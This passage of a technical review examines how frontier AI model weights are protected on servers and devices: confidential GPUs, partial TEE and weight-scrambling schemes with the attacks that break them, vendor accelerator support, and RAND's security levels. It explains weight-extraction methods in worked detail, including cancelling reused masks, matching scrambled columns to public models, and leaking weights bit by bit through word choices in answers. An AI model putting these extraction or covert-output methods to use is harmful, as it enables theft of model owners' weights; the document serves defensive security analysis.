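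Adapting the software costs money too. The best results needed patched serving programs, careful settings and staff who could find out why a GPU was idle, although NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the technology as something companies can extend to their existing virtual machines. Confidential mode makes idle GPUs harder to diagnose because it disables their usual measuring tools. Even the automatic selection of the fastest kernel worked badly until developers switched it to another clock. A large AI company can afford this work, while a small one might reasonably wait until the standard versions include the changes. Speed may still be a serious obstacle for anything that spans several servers. These studies measured machines and did not include surveys of operators, so the reasons for slow adoption remain partly a guess.

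None of the benchmarks test whether the protection works, either. A server runs just as fast after a thief has extracted its attestation key, and a 3% performance loss isn't worth accepting if the customer who owns the machine can read the weights anyway. Stronger protection could also change the figures, so an owner who wants TDX's optional integrity mode should measure the example model with it switched on.

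## Experiments with protecting only part of a model

A confidential GPU protects all of a model's weights, but many accelerators, including those in phones and older servers, have no TEE. Researchers have tried using the TEE in the main processor instead, keeping a secret part of the model or the calculation there while an unprotected GPU does most of the arithmetic.

Early versions of Intel's SGX had too little memory to protect more than part of a large model. They gave protected programs 128 MB, and a program that needed more had to keep swapping data in and out, which was very slow. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used VGG16, an image-recognition model of about 500 MB, which is roughly four times the limit; the example model is 5,000 times the limit. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an even lower figure,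 16 to 64 MB, for TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors. TDX and SEV-SNP have removed the memory limit on servers, but a main processor is still far slower than a GPU.

### Slalom: hiding the input

A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply the data by a matrix of weights, and non-linear steps, which apply a simple operation to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Slalom keeps the non-linear steps inside SGX and sends the multiplications to the GPU. In one test, the non-linear steps accounted for only about 1.5% of VGG16's computation.

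To hide the user's input x from the GPU, the TEE adds a random mask r and later removes its effect, using the rule

(x + r)W = xW + rW

Suppose the weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input is x = (5, 1).

1. Before the input arrives, the TEE picks r = (7, 6) and calculates rW = (32, 31).
2. The TEE sends the GPU x + r = (12, 7).
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (45, 40).
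4. The TEE subtracts (32, 31) and gets (13, 9), which is xW.

The real system does this arithmetic modulo a prime number, so the masked input looks completely random. With Slalom, models ran 4 to 11 times faster than they did entirely inside SGX, even counting the time spent checking the GPU's calculations.

But the GPU needs W in plaintext for step 3, so Slalom hides the user's input but not the weights. Tramèr and Boneh state that hiding the weights is not a goal. Step 1 takes as much work as the multiplication it replaces, so Slalom does it in advance. It uses each mask only once.

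### Shielding chosen layers

Other designers tried to protect the weights by putting the most revealing ones in the TEE. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such designs on small image-recognition models.

The attack works because most companies build a specialised model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. The attacker downloads the same public model and replaces its weights with the private ones wherever the TEE left them exposed. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the private model's answers to a small set of queries, less than 1% of the size of the original training data.

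The table compares the accuracy of the stolen copies with that of a copy made from the model's answers alone. A score of 1 means the exposed weights did not help the thief.

| What the TEE protected | System | Relative accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4.28 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights scrambled | ShadowNet | 4.28 |
| First four layers | Serdab | 4.03 |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92 |
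| Largest 1% of the weights | Magnitude | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of the layers | SOTER | 3.76 |
| Small added parts that hold all the private training | TEESlice | 1.23 |
| The whole model | None | 1.00 |

For one model that sorts pictures into ten categories, a copy made only from the model's answers was right 20% of the time, while the unprotected model was right 96% of the time. When SOTER hid a fifth of the layers, the thief's copy was still right 93% of the time.

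Hiding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict how many are enough. When they hid the last layers of one model, they had to run the whole model in the TEE for two data sets, but only 39% of the computation for two others.

The TEESlice paper attributes the weakness of earlier designs to splitting the model after training. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the owner can't pick out a small private part afterwards. TEESlice instead leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU, trains small additional parts on the private data, and keeps those parts in the TEE. It needed less than a tenth as much computation inside the TEE as the earlier designs. This works when most of the model is already public, but a developer who trains a frontier model from scratch has no public part to leave outside the TEE.

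### Scrambling the weights

Another approach is to scramble all the large weight matrices before giving them to the GPU and keep the key in the TEE. Unscrambling each result must take the TEE much less work than doing the multiplication, or there is no benefit to using the GPU. This requirement has made most of these schemes easy to break.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, reviewed nine schemes and found that most only reorder the columns of a matrix or multiply them by secret numbers. If a column is (3, 4), doubling it gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions either, so an attacker can match each scrambled column to the most similar one in the public model. Against the five schemes they tested, this attack produced copies 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 1.70 times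 for copies made from unprotected weights. If only some of the weights are scrambled, they also stand out from the smooth curve that the unaltered weights form when sorted, according to *MirageNet* (2026).

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. With the secret vector (1, −2), the column (3, 4) could become (3, 4) + 5 × (1, −2) = (8, −6), which is at right angles to the original. They argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much post-quantum cryptography.

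Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak about a year later in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). All the additions lie along the same secret direction, so an attacker who analyses the columns together can find that direction and remove it. The attack then matched at least 99.92% of the columns to the public model without querying the private model.

The hardness argument had also failed, because Wang and colleagues only rewrote their scheme to resemble Learning with Errors. They needed to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. Using more secret directions weakens the attack but increases the computation in the TEE. With 512 directions, a recovered language model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs in a two-way classification task, which is about chance level.

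*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why lightweight methods of scrambling weights keep failing. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well. But to correct each result, the TEE would have to multiply the input by the whole matrix of random numbers, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Lightweight masks therefore change only a few weights or follow a simple pattern, and an attacker can separate them from the weights.

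The Collapse attack worked on five schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) had reported a slowdown of only 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running a model entirely in the TEE. Copies stolen with Collapse scored 1.45 on average, compared with 1.46 with no protection. Some schemes replace their masks regularly as a precaution, but this gives an attacker using Collapse several differently masked versions of the same weights to compare.

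Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme that mixes rows and columns. It brought the average score down to 1.00, though one model still scored 1.31. They do not claim that it is secure in general, because they tested it only against Collapse, which they had designed to break other schemes. Their Python prototype was also slow, taking 903 milliseconds to run one block of a small language model. The GPU was calculating for only 5 of those milliseconds, and the rest went on scrambling, moving and unscrambling data. A better program would be faster, but it would still have to do all three for every block.

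### Reusing masks

All these attacks on scrambling start from a public model related to the private one. The attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't need such a model, so it is more relevant to frontier models. They studied a design based on TransLinkGuard, which reorders the weights and masks the data sent to the GPU, much as Slalom does.

A protected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 187 seconds to produce its first token when it used a fresh mask each time. Storing ten masks in advance and mixing them in random proportions cut this to 3.61 seconds. But the mixtures are not independent, so an attacker can remove them.

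In the Slalom example, suppose (7, 6) is the only stored mask, so that every mask is a multiple of it. An attacker who sees the masked input (12, 7) multiplies the first number by 6 and the second by 7, then subtracts:

6 × 12 − 7 × 7 = 23

The unmasked input (5, 1) gives the same result, 6 × 5 − 7 × 1 = 23, so the mask has cancelled out, as would any other multiple of it. The attacker has learned one fact about the two hidden numbers. In the Llama model, ten masks cover an input of 14,336 numbers, so cancelling them reveals almost everything about the input.

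The attacker then sends test inputs through the TEE and sees where each number ends up, which reveals the secret order of the weights. This took about six minutes for one layer, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. Saini and colleagues ran the attack on simulations of the protocol, not on a commercial product, and it also worked at the size of a 405-billion-parameter model.

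### CloakLM: disguising the memory layout

*CloakLM*, from June 2026, is meant for servers and leaves the weights unchanged. It assumes an attacker who obtains raw bytes from outside the serving software, for example through a probe on the PCIe connection, another customer's GPU on the same links, or a neighbouring machine. It also assumes that the server's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers can be trusted, whereas confidential computing treats the hypervisor as untrusted.

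Serving programs normally store each layer's weights in order in one stretch of GPU memory, so a thief can easily reassemble them. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle later. It also fills the spare capacity of the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could reassemble up to 11 GB of weights from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time, because 64 MB fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The meaningless traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. However, they only emulated the PCIe probe in software, and the stolen model in that test was a small image classifier.

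CloakLM reshuffled the pages about once every 1,500 steps without measurably slowing serving. Each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. The traffic also slows loading, by a stated 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 88 seconds for the 80 GB on each of the example model's GPUs. The true delay may be about half that, because the 8-billion-parameter model took 9.1 seconds longer to load, and a model of that size normally takes up 16 GB.

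CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It does not stop anyone who controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or who can read the tables that record where each page went. The last exception could matter a great deal because such tables can be stored in the GPU's own memory, where the GPUBreach attack altered them. A thief who dumps the whole memory may therefore get the tables along with the weights.

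The contents of each page are also unchanged. A 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights, far more than the columns that earlier attackers matched to public models. If the stolen model is related to a public one, matching its pages should be easier than matching columns. The CloakLM tests did not include this attack, only a search through possible page orders.

### Servers or devices

For a frontier model in a data centre, a confidential GPU is a better choice than partial protection. In the partial schemes, the TEE and the GPU must exchange data at nearly every layer for every token. Even with reused masks, a Llama model tested by Saini and colleagues produced only 18.6 tokens per second for eight simultaneous requests. A confidential B200 running a small model produced 1,179 tokens per second for the same number of requests. The B200 is a much newer GPU and the TEE software used only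 one thread, but these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A model trained from scratch would resist attacks that need a related public model. The owner could lose this protection if they released the weights of an earlier version or someone leaked them. Training from scratch would not help against the attack on reused masks.

CloakLM's shuffling adds little enough overhead to use on a confidential GPU, where it might hinder someone who managed to read plaintext HBM. Nobody seems to have tested that combination. The owner should probably leave out the meaningless traffic, because the encrypted route to the GPU is already slow.

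Partial protection makes more sense on phones, cars and older accelerators, where the owner often has no confidential GPU. Liu and colleagues note that mature GPU TEEs exist mainly on NVIDIA's recent server chips. Scrambling at least stops a user from getting the model just by copying a file, and losing a small fine-tuned model does less harm than losing a frontier model. However, *SLIM*, another recent proposal, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the existing scrambling schemes as either slow or insecure. The TrustZone-based design in *TZ-LLM* may be a sounder approach for small models. For now, a company that ships a scrambled model should expect a skilled user to recover it.

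## Products and deployed services: which AI accelerators support this protection

Large AI developers now use chips from several makers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1 from early 2026, reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025. If the owner of the example model loaded it onto NVIDIA GPUs and two other kinds of accelerator, NVIDIA's confidential mode would protect only the copies on the NVIDIA GPUs, and a thief could attack whichever kind had the weakest protection.

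The table compares what the makers document. "Not described" means the documents discussed below don't mention a feature, though the chip may still have it. "Not checked" is no evidence either way.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | Remote attestation | Encrypted links | Memory isolation | Can customers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | In the GPU | Yes, signed by the GPU | PCIe, and NVLink on Blackwell | Firewall around GPU memory | Yes |
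| AMD Instinct MI455X | In the GPU | Yes | Yes, optional between GPUs | Yes, but unclear whether HBM is encrypted | Racks due in late 2026 |
| Google TPU, Trillium and later | Yes | Yes, within Google's service | Between servers | "Comparable to a typical TEE" | Only through Google's service |
| AWS Trainium2 | In the server's Nitro chip | Of the server's software | Planned in 2024, not described since | Through the Nitro System | Yes |
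| Microsoft Maia | Unclear | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Intel AI accelerators | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### AMD adds protection inside the GPU

In early 2026, elsiejang1 concluded that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have this protection built in. AMD's GPUs relied on the main processor for it. AMD says its SEV technologies at first mainly isolated virtual machines within the processor. The SEV-TIO extension lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU or another device, but the GPU had no protected environment of its own.

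AMD's documents on its new MI455X make that part of the survey out of date. AMD describes a root of trust in the GPU's silicon, which blocks untrusted firmware, and a TEE that the GPU itself supports. In a July brochure, AMD (2026) also describes attestation of each device, including while it runs. The GPU gets its identity from DICE, a standard method of deriving a chip's keys from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. NVIDIA's chips do much the same. Runtime attestation could help because ordinary reports mainly describe the state at launch, but AMD doesn't explain what it measures.

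The MI455X also has 432 GB of memory, far more than the GPUs in the example, so two could hold all 640 GB of weights. AMD sells the chip as part of Helios, a design for a rack of 72 GPUs that an operator can divide into groups of four or more. In a group of four, each GPU would hold 160 GB of the example model.

Traffic between those four GPUs may not be encrypted. AMD's white paper describes a unit that "optionally" encrypts it with AES-256-GCM, while the brochure advertises "universal link encryption". Neither document explains whether the attestation report shows that the encryption is on, which an owner would want to know. The brochure also lists memory encryption but doesn't specify whether it covers the GPU's HBM or the main processor's memory. Buyers face the same doubt about NVIDIA's Blackwell.

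Helios is a reference design that other companies turn into products. In *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, AMD expects large deployments in the second half of 2026. AMD says another chip in the series, the MI430X, should follow in 2027. For now, the evidence for AMD's GPU protection consists of short passages in marketing documents. Outside researchers have had years to examine the H100 but hardly any time with the MI455X.

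### Google describes its TPUs in two ways

According to elsiejang1, a Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing at the accelerator level. The representative added that Google might plan to add it if demand grew. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with this capability as part of its highest security level.

A month after the workshop, Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs while keeping users' data from the company. In a technical brief, Google describes a "hardened TPU platform" with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform is available on Trillium, the sixth generation of TPUs, and later generations. The servers run only attested software, administrators cannot access the workloads, and Google has strengthened the machines against physical theft of data.

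Both statements can be true, because "comparable to" suggests that Google gets a similar result by securing the whole server, without building a standard TEE into the TPU. The newest TPU that elsiejang1 examined, TPUv7, has a root of trust and checks its software at startup, but elsiejang1 found no documentation of memory encryption on the chip.

The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) describes both the processors and the TPUs as relying on an AMD-based TEE that encrypts memory. But Google's brief, which is the better source, describes a separate arrangement for the TPUs, and InfoQ (2025) mentions AMD's technology only for "key services" and the virtual machines that receive requests.

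A company that rents TPUs to run its own model can't assume it gets the same protection, because Google built the hardened platform for its own service. Google's cloud customers can rent confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which would be the safer choice for the example model until Google documents more about TPUs.

### AWS protects the server around the chip

AWS relies on its Nitro System, a set of chips and software that runs its servers. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes separate cards for storage and networking, a small hypervisor that no one can log in to, and a security chip that serves as the root of trust. AWS says no operator has a way to reach data that customers send to an AI accelerator or GPU.

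Since September 2025, customers have been able to check part of this themselves. The customer builds a disk image for the server and measures everything in it. When a server starts from that image, NitroTPM, the Nitro System's TPM, reports what the server has loaded. AWS (2025) explains that its key service can then restrict the use of a key to servers whose measurements match, including servers with AI chips. The owner of the example model could therefore refuse the data key to a Trainium server running modified software.

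AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists server types with Trainium2 but none with Trainium3, which AWS released in December 2025. The same is true of the list in the AWS guide for its main regions. Either AWS has not updated the lists, or an owner who moves to Trainium3 loses this check.

Even on Trainium2, the measurement covers the disk image, and AWS mentions neither a report signed by the accelerator nor a measurement of the accelerator's firmware. In April 2024, AWS planned to extend encryption to Trainium2 in an "end-to-end encrypted flow" (Rama, 2024). Its current page on confidential computing describes memory encryption for its CPUs but doesn't mention such a flow.

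AWS offers unusually good evidence for the part it has built. The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design in 2023, and AWS's service terms include its promise about operator access. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines from one another. Wilson reports 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that, among other things, information can't leak between them. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests, but it covers the isolation software, not the Trainium chip.

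The arrangement gives a model's owner little protection against AWS itself, as with any cloud company that checks its own servers. Keeping the key outside AWS would not solve this, because AWS also designs the security chip and supplies the attestation.

### Microsoft, Intel and Huawei

In *Maia 200*, Guthrie writes that Microsoft has opened a preview of the programming tools for its newest accelerator. Russinovich's slides on the older Maia 100 include a diagram with a block labelled "Security Management", but the label doesn't establish that the block is a root of trust or that a customer could get a signed report from it.

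Intel's TDX protects the main processor, so it doesn't show whether Intel's separate AI accelerators are protected. Researchers have proposed Ascend-CC, a protected design for Huawei's chips, but the proposal doesn't show whether Huawei sells chips with this protection.

### Anthropic's two routes

The design study by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to include an accelerator in a protected system. Either the accelerator has its own TEE, or the designer attaches an accelerator without one to a TEE on the main processor.

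If an accelerator has a TEE, the weights can be delivered to it in two ways. In the first, which is simpler for the server, only the accelerator receives the decryption key. The main processor needs no TEE because it passes on ciphertext that it can't read. In the second, the processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's loading sequence works the second way, which is why attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors matter so much to the owner of a model on NVIDIA's GPUs.

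If the accelerator alone could obtain the key, an interposer on the server's memory modules would record only encrypted weights. The accelerator would have to prove its state to the key broker, receive the key and decrypt the files itself. Its firmware, which outsiders usually can't inspect, would have to do more work and be trusted more.

The bridge from a processor's TEE suits older or simpler accelerators. One version uses hardware to ensure that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores. Another treats the whole virtual machine, including the attached accelerator, as the TEE. This needs no special connection, but an attacker can then target the operating system and all its services. AWS's arrangement for Trainium resembles the second version.

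Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the bridge is "not airtight". The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and side-channel attacks may reveal information. The accelerator still needs its own protections, such as memory encryption and a way to turn off debugging. A maker that provides all of these has already done much of the work of building a native TEE.

The study treats the accelerators as a single device and leaves out the links between them. For the example model, these are the connections among all eight GPUs.

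### Where the key is kept and who builds the software

Much of the study concerns mistakes that good hardware can't prevent. In one of its examples, an owner keeps the encrypted weights and the key service in the same cloud account. A thief who takes over the administrator's login can then find the encrypted files, edit the key's access policy and decrypt the model without defeating the TEE.

The owner can avoid this by running the key service on a separate machine, but then has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. However, some protected virtual machines have no permanent private storage, so it is hard to keep a key there through a restart. For a particularly risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the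 weights, so that it can't answer unexpected requests at other times.

The program inside the TEE is another problem because it handles everyone's secrets. The customer may worry that a program built by the model's owner copies prompts, and the owner may worry that one built by the operator copies weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the source code to every party and using a reproducible build, so each can check the program for itself.

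They also advise removing unnecessary third-party software and protecting the machines that build the program. A speaker at a 2016 security conference showed that one build process for Intel's SGX downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced those tools and altered the program before any TEE measured it.

Finally, unless training also took place in a TEE, the owner has to deal with a plaintext copy of the weights from before encryption. The study's simplest remedy is to secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy that copy once the encrypted one is ready.

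### Common parts for different chips

An owner who uses several accelerators can have one key broker check them all only if the chips prove their state in similar ways. NVIDIA and AMD both support SPDM, the standard for identifying devices and exchanging keys. AMD's SEV-TIO and the direct connection NVIDIA has announced are both based on TDISP, which lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device.

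A shared standard doesn't make the products interchangeable. SEV-TIO was built around PCIe, but the MI455X connects to its processor through AMD's own Infinity Fabric. AMD calls the GPU's protection "Trusted I/O" without explaining how the standard applies to that link. Each maker also decides which parts of its firmware to measure, so valid SPDM reports from two makers can cover very different parts of their firmware.

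Caliptra is an open-source root of trust with contributions from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduced it as a block that a chipmaker can build into a processor, GPU or other accelerator. Caliptra gives the chip an identity, measures its firmware and signs the evidence.

Outside experts can read Caliptra's design, which they can't do with most of NVIDIA's firmware, but they still need some assurance that the factory built the published design. Caliptra also doesn't protect the weights by itself. A chip with a perfect root of trust could still send its weights over an unencrypted link, and its attestation report would be accurate even though the weights were poorly protected.

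The newer version, Caliptra 2.0, also addresses the risk that quantum computers could one day forge signatures. Microsoft (2025) presented it with Adams Bridge, an open-source hardware unit for post-quantum cryptography. A separate part, L.O.C.K., protects the keys of storage drives, which is useful for the encrypted copy of the weights on disk. Adams Bridge can help only chips built with it, because an update cannot add a hardware block to a GPU already in a data centre.

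Official guidance has been slower. As elsiejang1 points out, NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA released the first confidential GPU. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft from May (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), now describes how to run an encrypted AI model in a protected virtual machine and release the model's key after attestation. The draft places the secure enclaves within the processor, and its worked example uses sample health data.

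### Why HSMs and accelerators fit poorly

An HSM buyer can start with the module's FIPS 140-3 certificate. An accelerator maker could obtain one too, but a certificate for the small block that encrypts traffic would not cover the firewall around the example model's weights.

The comparison above doesn't cover certificates, so it doesn't show whether any AI accelerator has been validated for more than a cryptographic block. A buyer can look this up in NIST's public list, and should check whether the certified boundary includes the GPU's main memory.

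Yearly product cycles make broad certification unattractive. AWS released Trainium3 a year after Trainium2. *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (Futuriom, 2025) compares this pace with NVIDIA's. A certificate normally stays active for five years, during which a maker on that schedule could release five newer generations and would update firmware even more often.

The interfaces differ for a similar reason. HSMs from different makers can support the same PKCS#11 commands because their customers want a limited set of operations. AI developers want to run any calculation as fast as the chip allows. For this, NVIDIA offers CUDA, AMD offers ROCm, and Microsoft offers its own tools for Maia. Each gives the customer's program broad access to the chip, and a laboratory can't test every program a customer might run.

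Closed firmware makes independent testing harder. AMD publishes ROCm, the software programmers use to run models, as open source, but that doesn't let them inspect the firmware that keeps one customer's weights away from other customers.

Accelerators could still meet a high security standard. A maker could put the functions that control memory and keys in a small, stable part of the chip and have a laboratory examine that part, while the rest changes every year. Caliptra is a step in this direction, but it covers only identity and measurement and leaves memory isolation to the chipmaker.

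### Apple and Google protect users first

The best-known services that use these technologies protect conversations, and their makers say much less about weights. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and ran it on servers with its own chips. In 2026 the service began expanding to Google's data centres. NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs in those data centres run models that Apple and Google built together.

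Google Cloud lists Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip as the main parts. The owner of the example model could use almost the same combination. Apple's decision to send its users' requests to another company's servers is good evidence that confidential GPUs are ready for a large commercial service. It is weaker evidence that they resist physical attack, because Google guards the buildings.

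Google's Private AI Compute has a similar purpose. The user's device checks that it is talking to an approved server, then encrypts the request. Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that this keeps even Google from reading it. Relays run by other companies hide the user's internet address. According to InfoQ, the servers keep a request and its results only as long as needed to answer it.

These measures give the weights much less protection. An intruder who breaks into a server can't read requests it has already discarded, but the weights stay in memory until the service stops, so a single successful break-in is enough to take the whole model. Hiding a user's address makes it harder to single out one person's conversation, but a thief who wants the weights can attack any server that holds a copy.

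The two kinds of protection also depend on different checks. Protecting a conversation requires the user's phone to send data only to approved servers, while protecting the weights requires a key broker to release the decryption key only to approved servers. A service could protect every prompt and still load its model from an unencrypted disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two protections as separate goals, and a system can meet either or both.

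Some of the measures help protect both users' data and model weights. If administrators can't log in to Google's servers, a dishonest employee will find it harder to copy either. Google also wants its servers to resist physical theft of data, which would protect the weights too. But Google owns the weights it serves, so it doesn't need to prove to an outside model owner that its own staff can't reach them. Apple's models run on another company's machines, and the hardware could also protect Apple's share of the investment. The announcements by NVIDIA and Google Cloud are mainly about users' privacy.

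### How much of this is switched on

None of these makers' documents gives the share of accelerators that run in a protected mode. AMD's encryption between GPUs is optional, and operators have to turn on NVIDIA's confidential mode. A cloud company can therefore list such protection even if most of its customers leave it off.

The little evidence about demand is anecdotal. At the October 2025 workshop, elsiejang1 learned that NVIDIA began its research on confidential GPUs because one customer asked for it. Google's representative was still waiting for more interest in a TPU version. Apple has since chosen Blackwell, which suggests that demand has grown, though one very large customer can't represent the whole market.

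Developers' practices are even harder to judge from outside. Anthropic helped write a detailed design for confidential inference in 2025, but the document presents principles and does not report which of the company's servers follow them. Google and Microsoft make chips mainly for their own use, so they also have less reason to publish security manuals than a company that sells chips to others. If they don't mention a feature, it may not exist, or they may see no need to describe it.

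The owner of the example model can check that a single server is using this protection by withholding the data key until the server produces a valid attestation report. Outsiders cannot check a frontier developer's whole fleet this way and would need an auditor with access to the machines or their attestation records.

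## Expert assessments and security standards: is confidential computing enough for model weights?

Even if a server's confidential computing is perfect, an attacker can still steal the model by finding an unencrypted copy elsewhere or bribing an engineer with access. RAND interviewed 32 experts about such risks for a 2024 study (its conclusion gives the number as 31). They included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The study describes 38 attacks in nine categories, from software flaws to human spies.

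The experts also estimated each attack's chance of success against an average technology company. Their combined estimate for bribing or persuading an employee was 60 to 80% if the attacker was a major criminal group and over 80% if it was one of the most capable states. RAND warns that heavy investment in defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another.

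### RAND's five security levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of what RAND adds at each level to protect the weights.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted storage and a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
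| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; a hardware limit on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or an HSM-like device for AI; eight independent layers |

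An independent layer should keep the weights safe even if every other layer has failed. By this definition, a flawless confidential GPU would supply only one of the four layers that RAND recommends for SL4.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not "production-ready" in mid-2024. As a statement about running a service, that is now out of date. Apple has chosen confidential GPUs for some of its users' requests, and adapted software keeps the loss of speed small. However, RAND also set conditions for using the technology at SL4, and current products don't fully meet them:

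- The TEE must resist physical attacks. Chipmakers still exclude the more sophisticated ones, and interposers have defeated the main processor's protection.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. In most current designs, a key broker sends it in from outside.
- The TEE must run only code that the owner has specified in advance and that someone has audited and signed. Attestation can enforce a list of approved software, but outsiders cannot audit NVIDIA's closed firmware.
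- The code must output the model's response and nothing else. This depends on the people who write and review the code.

A later RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less careful about physical attacks. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", and lists Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV as off-the-shelf options. The interposer attacks contradict the claim for both.

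### What approved code can give away

A TEE runs any program on the owner's approved list, so the weights are only as safe as that program. An inference program processes text from untrusted users. If a crafted prompt triggers a bug that lets an attacker run commands, those commands run inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights. The launch measurement would still match, because it was taken before the attack. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes this kind of attack.

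Such bugs are likely because AI software is large and changes quickly. In an interview, Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said he considers AI software less secure than most, partly because it depends on so many outside packages (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The documentation of some of these tools warns against using them in a secure environment. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict review it wants at SL4.

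A rogue developer could also leak the weights on purpose, without an obvious export command. Whenever two words would fit equally well in an answer, the program could output one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. A server that writes 10,000 tokens per second and hides one bit in each would need about 16 years to send the example model's 640 GB, but a hundred servers sending different parts could finish in two months, and every attestation report in that time would be correct.

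The number of people who could do this matters. Nevo imagines a company in which 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to leak them. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. Confidential computing takes administrators off the list of people who can read the weights, but adds anyone who can approve code. With five approvers who can each act alone, the same calculation gives a risk of about 10%. If two of them have to agree, it falls to about 0.4%. RAND asks for at least two approvals for sensitive code from SL3 upwards.

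RAND also wants to restrict what approved code can do. For a public service, a safe interface accepts text and returns only tokens or their probabilities. An interface that returns one weight at a time is unsafe, because a thief can call it once for each weight. Researchers need more freedom, which creates subtler gaps. If they can choose any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), they can define it as the value of weight number 7, and the program then reports that weight.

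### A device with no export command

At SL5, RAND proposes "HSM-like devices" for AI. An ordinary HSM can sign a message without releasing the key. The AI version would answer a prompt without releasing the weights. RAND's Appendix B suggests how an owner would use one:

1. The owner loads the weights into the device inside a completely isolated network. If training took place there, no other storage device may carry the weights out.
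2. The device receives a prompt and runs the whole model internally.
3. It returns a limited output, such as the next tokens of the answer.
4. It can also fine-tune the model, but only with settings that would not reveal the weights over all the requests it is likely to handle in its lifetime.

The device would have no command for exporting weights, and its hardware would enforce this. A TEE lacks such a command only if its programmers left it out and no attacker has found a way to add one.

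RAND calls for a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". The standard has only four levels, so "Level 6" is probably a mistake. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends seeking advice from national security agencies.

RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and several design problems remain. For the example model, an engineer would have to put all eight GPUs in one cooled enclosure or extend the protection to the links between several enclosures. The owner would also want to copy the model to new devices when traffic rises, but the device is supposed to prevent copying. RAND does not settle whether it should allow these copies.

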